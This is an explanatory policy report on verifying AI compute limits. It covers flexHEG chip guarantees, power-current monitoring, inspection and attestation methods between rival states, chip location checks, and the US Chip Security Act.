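Proponents reply that the rules can change as the technology does. A guarantee processor accepts new rules if enough designated parties sign them, for example five out of seven. Each chip could also need a regularly renewed licence that names the oldest permitted version of the rules, to stop owners from ignoring updates. Regulators could then lower the limit as training becomes more efficient, or add a separate rule for reinforcement learning.

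Setting the limit in renewable licences addresses the objection that a fixed number goes out of date, but regulators still have to know what the new number should be. They also have to act early, because a lower limit takes effect only when licences are renewed. If licences last three months, an owner with 100,000 chips could complete three runs at the old limit before the lower one took effect. Shorter licences reduce this delay but mean more work for operators and more harm if a renewal fails.

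Whoever can change the rules also gains power over everyone who depends on the chips. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a global system would have "significant potential for abuse". They suggest requiring several major states to approve each rule, or configuring the chips only to report on their use, not block it. Chips could also have a permanent set of minimum rights, such as permission to run in small clusters, that no update could remove. But if the permanent part contained a security flaw, nobody could reliably repair it. Formal verification would be especially valuable for that part, though it would require a precise definition of the updates to forbid, such as those that add a backdoor.

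Security is another weak point. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne found only four devices on sale with the highest US certification for tamper protection. They think states can probably break even the best existing enclosures, although nobody outside government knows the cost per device. Breaking one chip would not help much with a training run that needs 100,000, so an enclosure could still be useful if each attack is slow and expensive.

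Petrie and Aarne suggest that extra costs of 1–2% would be acceptable in typical cases and 5% if regulations required it. They don't yet know whether a finished design could meet those figures. They estimate that new chips with flexHEG built in would take about four to eight years to replace older ones at the frontier of AI development. Adding it to existing servers might take two to four years if the work went smoothly. As *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes, older chips would meanwhile keep running with few or no guarantees, and 100,000 of them could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month.

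### Prototypes by late 2026

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) predicted that a concerted effort could produce compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. By April 2025, a prototype could measure a chip's power use in detail, but it lacked the interlock and counting method needed to enforce a cap. A year later, Ansari still described on-chip compute metering as technically plausible but said it had no working prototype. Ammann and Dalrymple propose a three-year programme, costing about $30 million, to build a mature prototype.

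Some of the parts are being developed separately. *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026) reports that AMD is building protection against physical attacks into the back of the silicon. This could reduce the protection an enclosure has to provide, but it doesn't count or limit computation.

Measuring power from outside the chip has produced the most concrete results. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a coil around the supply cable to record 23.4 hours of the current flowing into a GPU. A model trained only on current recorded during idling and inference flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. When training alternated with inference, the monitor detected all 188 training episodes, typically within three seconds.

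Kimpson's monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 chips with separate monitors would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, so a data centre would need some way to combine the signals. The monitor also failed without warning in one case. If the operator secretly ran training while the monitor was learning what permitted work looks like, it could later miss hidden training. The method detects training but does not count the operations or stop the chip.

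David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, concluded on 1 December that tools for verifying AI workloads were not ready to deploy. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, observes growing interest in checking that data centres run only inference. That check is arguably easier than enforcing a limit of 10^26 FLOP on training, because confirming a training job of any size is enough to show a violation.

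## Checking a rival's data centres against an agreed limit

Suppose two rival states agree that neither will use more than 10^26 FLOP to train a model. Each has a million AI chips like the one in the previous section's example, and each wants evidence that the other is keeping to the limit. Arms-control specialists call gathering this evidence "verification", although it relies mostly on inspections and measurements and only occasionally on mathematical proof.

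In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues use "Prover" for the state that must show its compliance and "Verifier" for the state that examines the evidence. Under this agreement, each state plays both roles.

### Why the owner's proof may not convince the other side

Suppose the Prover's chips contain a circuit that stops any training run at the agreed limit, and engineers have proved that the circuit's design does this. The Verifier can check the proof on its own computers, but the proof doesn't show that the chips match the design. Even if the Prover supervised the factory and knows that they match, the Verifier has only the Prover's word for it. The Prover could have ordered the chipmaker to add a hidden circuit that pauses the count, or to hand over the keys that sign attestation reports, so that unlimited chips could pass as limited ones. The proof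 also doesn't cover chips that the Prover keeps somewhere else.

The Prover also worries that a device supplied by the Verifier to monitor the chips might copy the weights of secret models or shut the chips down in a crisis. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and consider it the central political difficulty for some agreements.

They wanted their proposals to work even in bad conditions, so they assumed that developers can spread training over many small data centres at little cost and that better algorithms will quickly increase what a given amount of compute can achieve. They also assumed that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover even that.

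### How little chip time a violation takes

In a year, a million chips supply 365 million chip-days. Training a model with 10^26 FLOP takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 0.8% of the total, so a Verifier that has confirmed how the Prover used 99% of its chip time still can't rule out a violation.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the Verifier's job into two tasks, confirming that the declared uses of chips comply with the rules and showing that there are no undeclared uses. The methods differ in which task they help with, how a state could cheat, and what an honest state has to reveal.

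### Counting chips

Inspectors can visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that no one removes any. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think this could start immediately if states gave inspectors access.

To cheat, a state would have to keep some chips out of the first count, or replace counted chips with dummies without the cameras showing it. An honest state reveals where its data centres are and how much computing power each has, which may expose military sites. Inspectors can count chips without seeing any code or weights, but this means they don't learn what the chips are computing.

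Scher and Thiergart advise against inspecting only the largest sites, because several sites with about 5,000 chips each could train a large model together. A state planning to cheat would have good reason to spread the work this way.

### Sealed monitors on cables and power lines

A network tap records the data passing between chips. Both states would examine its design and seal it in place. A computer that both trust would then compare the recorded data with what the Prover says the chips were doing. FlexHEG's interlock is a strong version of this.

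A simpler monitor only enforces a limit on links between groups of chips, like the one in the previous section. In Scher and Thiergart's version, each group has 128 chips, and its outside connection can carry the text that users send and receive, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange in training. The method probably needs only minor changes to existing technology, and the Verifier never sees any code. A cheater would have to compress the training updates to fit through the slow connection, or add a link that the inspectors don't find. The limit also blocks permitted training runs that need more than 128 chips, so it suits data centres that only answer queries.

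Power meters reveal even less, but they are easier to fool. Kimpson's monitor of GPU supply current could miss hidden training if the operator had already been training secretly during the monitor's learning phase, and a state would have many opportunities to do that. Scher and Thiergart expect workloads to be hard to identify from power use when a state is trying to disguise them, though temporary access to the code would help.

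### Re-running a sample of the work

The Prover can also declare each training job in full and let the Verifier check parts of it:

1. During the job, the Prover regularly saves the weights. It gives the Verifier hashes of these files, of the training program and of the data, so it can't change any of them later without detection.
2. The Verifier picks some of the intervals between saved files at random.
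3. A trusted computer repeats the training in each chosen interval and compares the result with the next saved file.

Suppose a job has 10,000 intervals and the Prover has falsified 1% of them. If the Verifier checks 300, it has about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of missing every false one. For a job of 10^26 FLOP, repeating that 3% of the work would take 1,000 chips about 86 days.

Even an honest Prover's results may also differ slightly when the computation is repeated, because rounding depends on the order of operations. The Verifier has to allow for small differences or require the Prover to use a fixed order. The implementation problems that Baker and colleagues analyse include how to repeat a model's computations exactly.

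A cheater could hide a secret job without falsifying any interval, by declaring a deliberately slow program, running a faster one that gives the same results, and using the time saved for the secret job. The Verifier would also have to estimate how long the declared work should take on those chips. Baker and colleagues count this estimate among the open problems, along with detecting programs and data designed to deceive a partial re-run.

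The trusted computer needs the Prover's code, data and weights, which are its most valuable secrets. Harack and colleagues propose a mutually verified data centre, where both states can check the hardware and software and only agreed results leave the building. Formal verification could help because both states can check a proof for themselves. The program that compares the files must output only "match" or "no match", so its specification is short. The states would still have to agree on where to buy the chips and who guards the building, and Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

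### Reports signed by the chips

Remote attestation does not require an inspector on site. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes how two sides could already use it on recent chips to run a joint test. One side supplies a model and the other supplies test questions. The chip runs a program that both sides have reviewed, and each side learns only the final score.

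The report reveals little more than hashes, which don't disclose the weights, though identical hashes from two data centres show that both run the same model. A cheater would have to extract a signing key from one of its own chips or get one from the manufacturer. Researchers have already extracted such keys, and a state has more time and better equipment, so the UN board doubts that the protection would hold against every state. Baker and colleagues add that states may have to replace chips that are too insecure for this use.

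### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a company could prove that a model whose weights have a certain hash gave a certain answer, while keeping the weights secret. The Verifier doesn't need to trust the chip that did the calculation.

Many such systems turn the whole calculation into a claim that two polynomials are equal. Two different polynomials of degree d have the same value at d points at most. If d is a billion and the Verifier tests one point chosen at random from 2^128, a false claim has about a 3 in 10^30 chance of passing. The Prover commits to its polynomials before the point is chosen, so it can't adjust them to fit. It also adds random numbers to hide the secret values.

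These proofs take far more computation than the work they verify. zkLLM, a system published in 2024, needed up to 15 minutes to prove one pass of text through a model with 13 billion parameters. The pass takes less than a second on a similar chip, so the proof takes roughly a thousand times as long. Training is harder to prove. Kaizen, another system from that year, took about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image network with only 10 million parameters.

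If a proof takes a thousand times as much computation as the training it covers, proving a 29-day run on 100,000 chips would occupy the same chips for about 80 years. Newer proof systems are faster, but even a hundredfold improvement would leave the proof needing ten times as much computation as the training. For now, the method is practical only for small parts of a job.

A state that wanted to cheat would have to break the cryptography behind a zero-knowledge proof to forge one. It would be much easier to train the forbidden model on other chips and provide no proofs for them, because a proof can show what a given computer did but can't rule out training elsewhere.

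### What states could check now, and what needs years of work

Harack and colleagues compared agreements that states could check today with those they could check after five years of serious effort:

| Agreement | Checkable today? | After five years of work? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared AI project | Yes | Yes |
| Share chips or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
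| Detect and respond to AI emergencies in computer systems | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

A limit on training compute belongs in the fourth row. Harack and colleagues propose checking compliance by installing special-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres and building a mutually verified data centre. Weapons remain difficult to check because they move around and armies don't want rivals to examine them.

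Scher and Thiergart sound more optimistic about the near future. They think many agreements could be checked even if states needed them very soon, though they also find that most of the mechanisms need years of research. The two studies differ mainly in how much access they expect. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political support and rely on physical inspections where technology is missing, whereas Harack and colleagues look for methods that protect even military secrets. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version of the flexHEG hardware in under two years and then add it to existing chips.

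The UN board considers a reporting system technically feasible. A developer would notify its government or an international body before a large training run, and the company renting out the chips would confirm that the developer had done so before granting access. This would work for companies that rent chips from an honest provider, but not for a state that owns its data centres and wants to cheat. The board found no consensus among experts on whether anyone could build hardware that would satisfy rival states. The most optimistic estimate that reaching production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic consider it impossible.

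The agreement between these studies is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the same people worked on them. Harack, Trager, Scher, Baker and Miles Brundage took part in the discussion behind the UN brief. Brundage also co-wrote the studies led by Harack and Baker. Dalrymple and Ammann, who promote flexHEG, reviewed the brief.

### Chips that nobody declared

Every method so far applies to chips the Verifier knows about. About 7,900 undeclared chips could reach 10^26 FLOP in a year while drawing less than 10 megawatts before cooling, which is little compared with a large data centre. If training efficiency keeps doubling every eight months, then two years later about 1,000 chips could train an equally capable model in a year, using only an eighth of the permitted compute.

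Scher and Thiergart would therefore track chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, and the UN board reports that one of them, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90%. Inspectors could compare its production records with the declared inventories. This would work less well for chips sold before the agreement or made in a factory that the Prover controls.

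Smuggling is already a problem. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that its AI chips were being diverted. According to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026), he told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." The Russian state agency Sputnik, citing NBC, reported in *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026) that US prosecutors charged three people in March with illegally moving servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China. If a chip and its share of a server cost $40,000, that sum would buy more than 60,000 chips, about eight times as many as the hidden cluster needs.

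Baker and colleagues propose three ways to find hidden chips without relying on the chips themselves: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and spying. States could use these with little preparation, but how well they work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. If 200 people know, and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 87%. With 20 people, it is 18%. A state can choose loyal staff and threaten them, and AI agents that run training jobs could reduce the number of people who need to know.

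### Finding a chip by timing its replies

Location checks are the closest of these measures to widespread use. They could reveal when a chip has left the place where its owner declared it. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond through empty space and about 200 kilometres through optical fibre, so the time a chip takes to answer limits how far away it can be:

1. A trusted server sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a timer.
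2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature.

A server can check how far away a chip is by sending it a signal and timing the reply. The signal covers the distance twice and can't travel faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply takes t milliseconds, the chip is at most 150 × t kilometres away. Suppose a chip is licensed for Singapore, and a server there gets its reply in 4 milliseconds. The chip must be within 600 kilometres of the server. From Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, the reply would take at least 17 milliseconds.

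The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make the signal travel faster than light. A chip that is where its owner says it is may fail the check because its cable takes a detour, but a distant chip can't pass unless its key is somewhere closer. Scher and Thiergart regard key theft as the main security problem. A smuggler who extracts the key from a chip in Shenzhen can put it in a cheap computer in Singapore and answer from there. The check only locates the key, so engineers have to make sure that the key can't leave the chip.

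With a timing check, an honest owner reveals only a chip's rough location. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* describes a check that identifies the country a chip is in, and says Alphabet reportedly tracks its own AI chips in a similar way. A chip in Hong Kong would be hard to distinguish by timing from one across the border in Shenzhen. Timing also doesn't show who is using a chip, so a foreign developer could rent chips that never leave Singapore. A smuggled chip could avoid the check by staying offline.

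### The Chip Security Act

Eight members of the US House of Representatives introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The bill would require location checks on advanced AI chips that leave the country.

The bill was close to passing in early December 2026 but was not yet law. The leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on 8 December. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that the defence bill includes the Chip Security Act and two other export laws, and that a House committee was due to consider it the next day, before final votes in both chambers. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

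Another of the laws, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips and their equivalents to China for at least 18 months. The US still allows sales of the previous generation, the H200, case by case (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The Match Act concerns chipmaking machines. In June, the US Commerce Department announced that it had closed a loophole for exports through third countries.

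The Chip Security Act may not lead to timing checks. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" and lets it choose among several kinds, including periodic inspections. Rehman argues that inspections should be random, because an owner who knows the date can move chips beforehand. This seems right, although the final text may differ from the March version.

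Nvidia announced a tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. It lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country a chip is in. Customers choose whether to use it, so a smuggler would leave it off.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The association's members also fear losing exports. Three companies that support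 the bill develop location technology, so they have a commercial interest too.

China objects that tracking could give the US control over the chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and pointed to American calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors. A timing check needs only a signed reply from the chip, not a way to switch it off, but a buyer would have to examine the chip's software to confirm that nothing else has been added.

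Foster wants to go further with a bill planned for 2027, which would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. The chip would have to present the licence before it could connect to other chips. This would make smuggled chips less useful as well as easier to notice, but it would also give the US the kind of control that China fears. The present bill covers only exports, so a rival would learn nothing from it about chips inside the US. States using location checks for a mutual limit would need to apply them to both sides and agree on who runs the servers.
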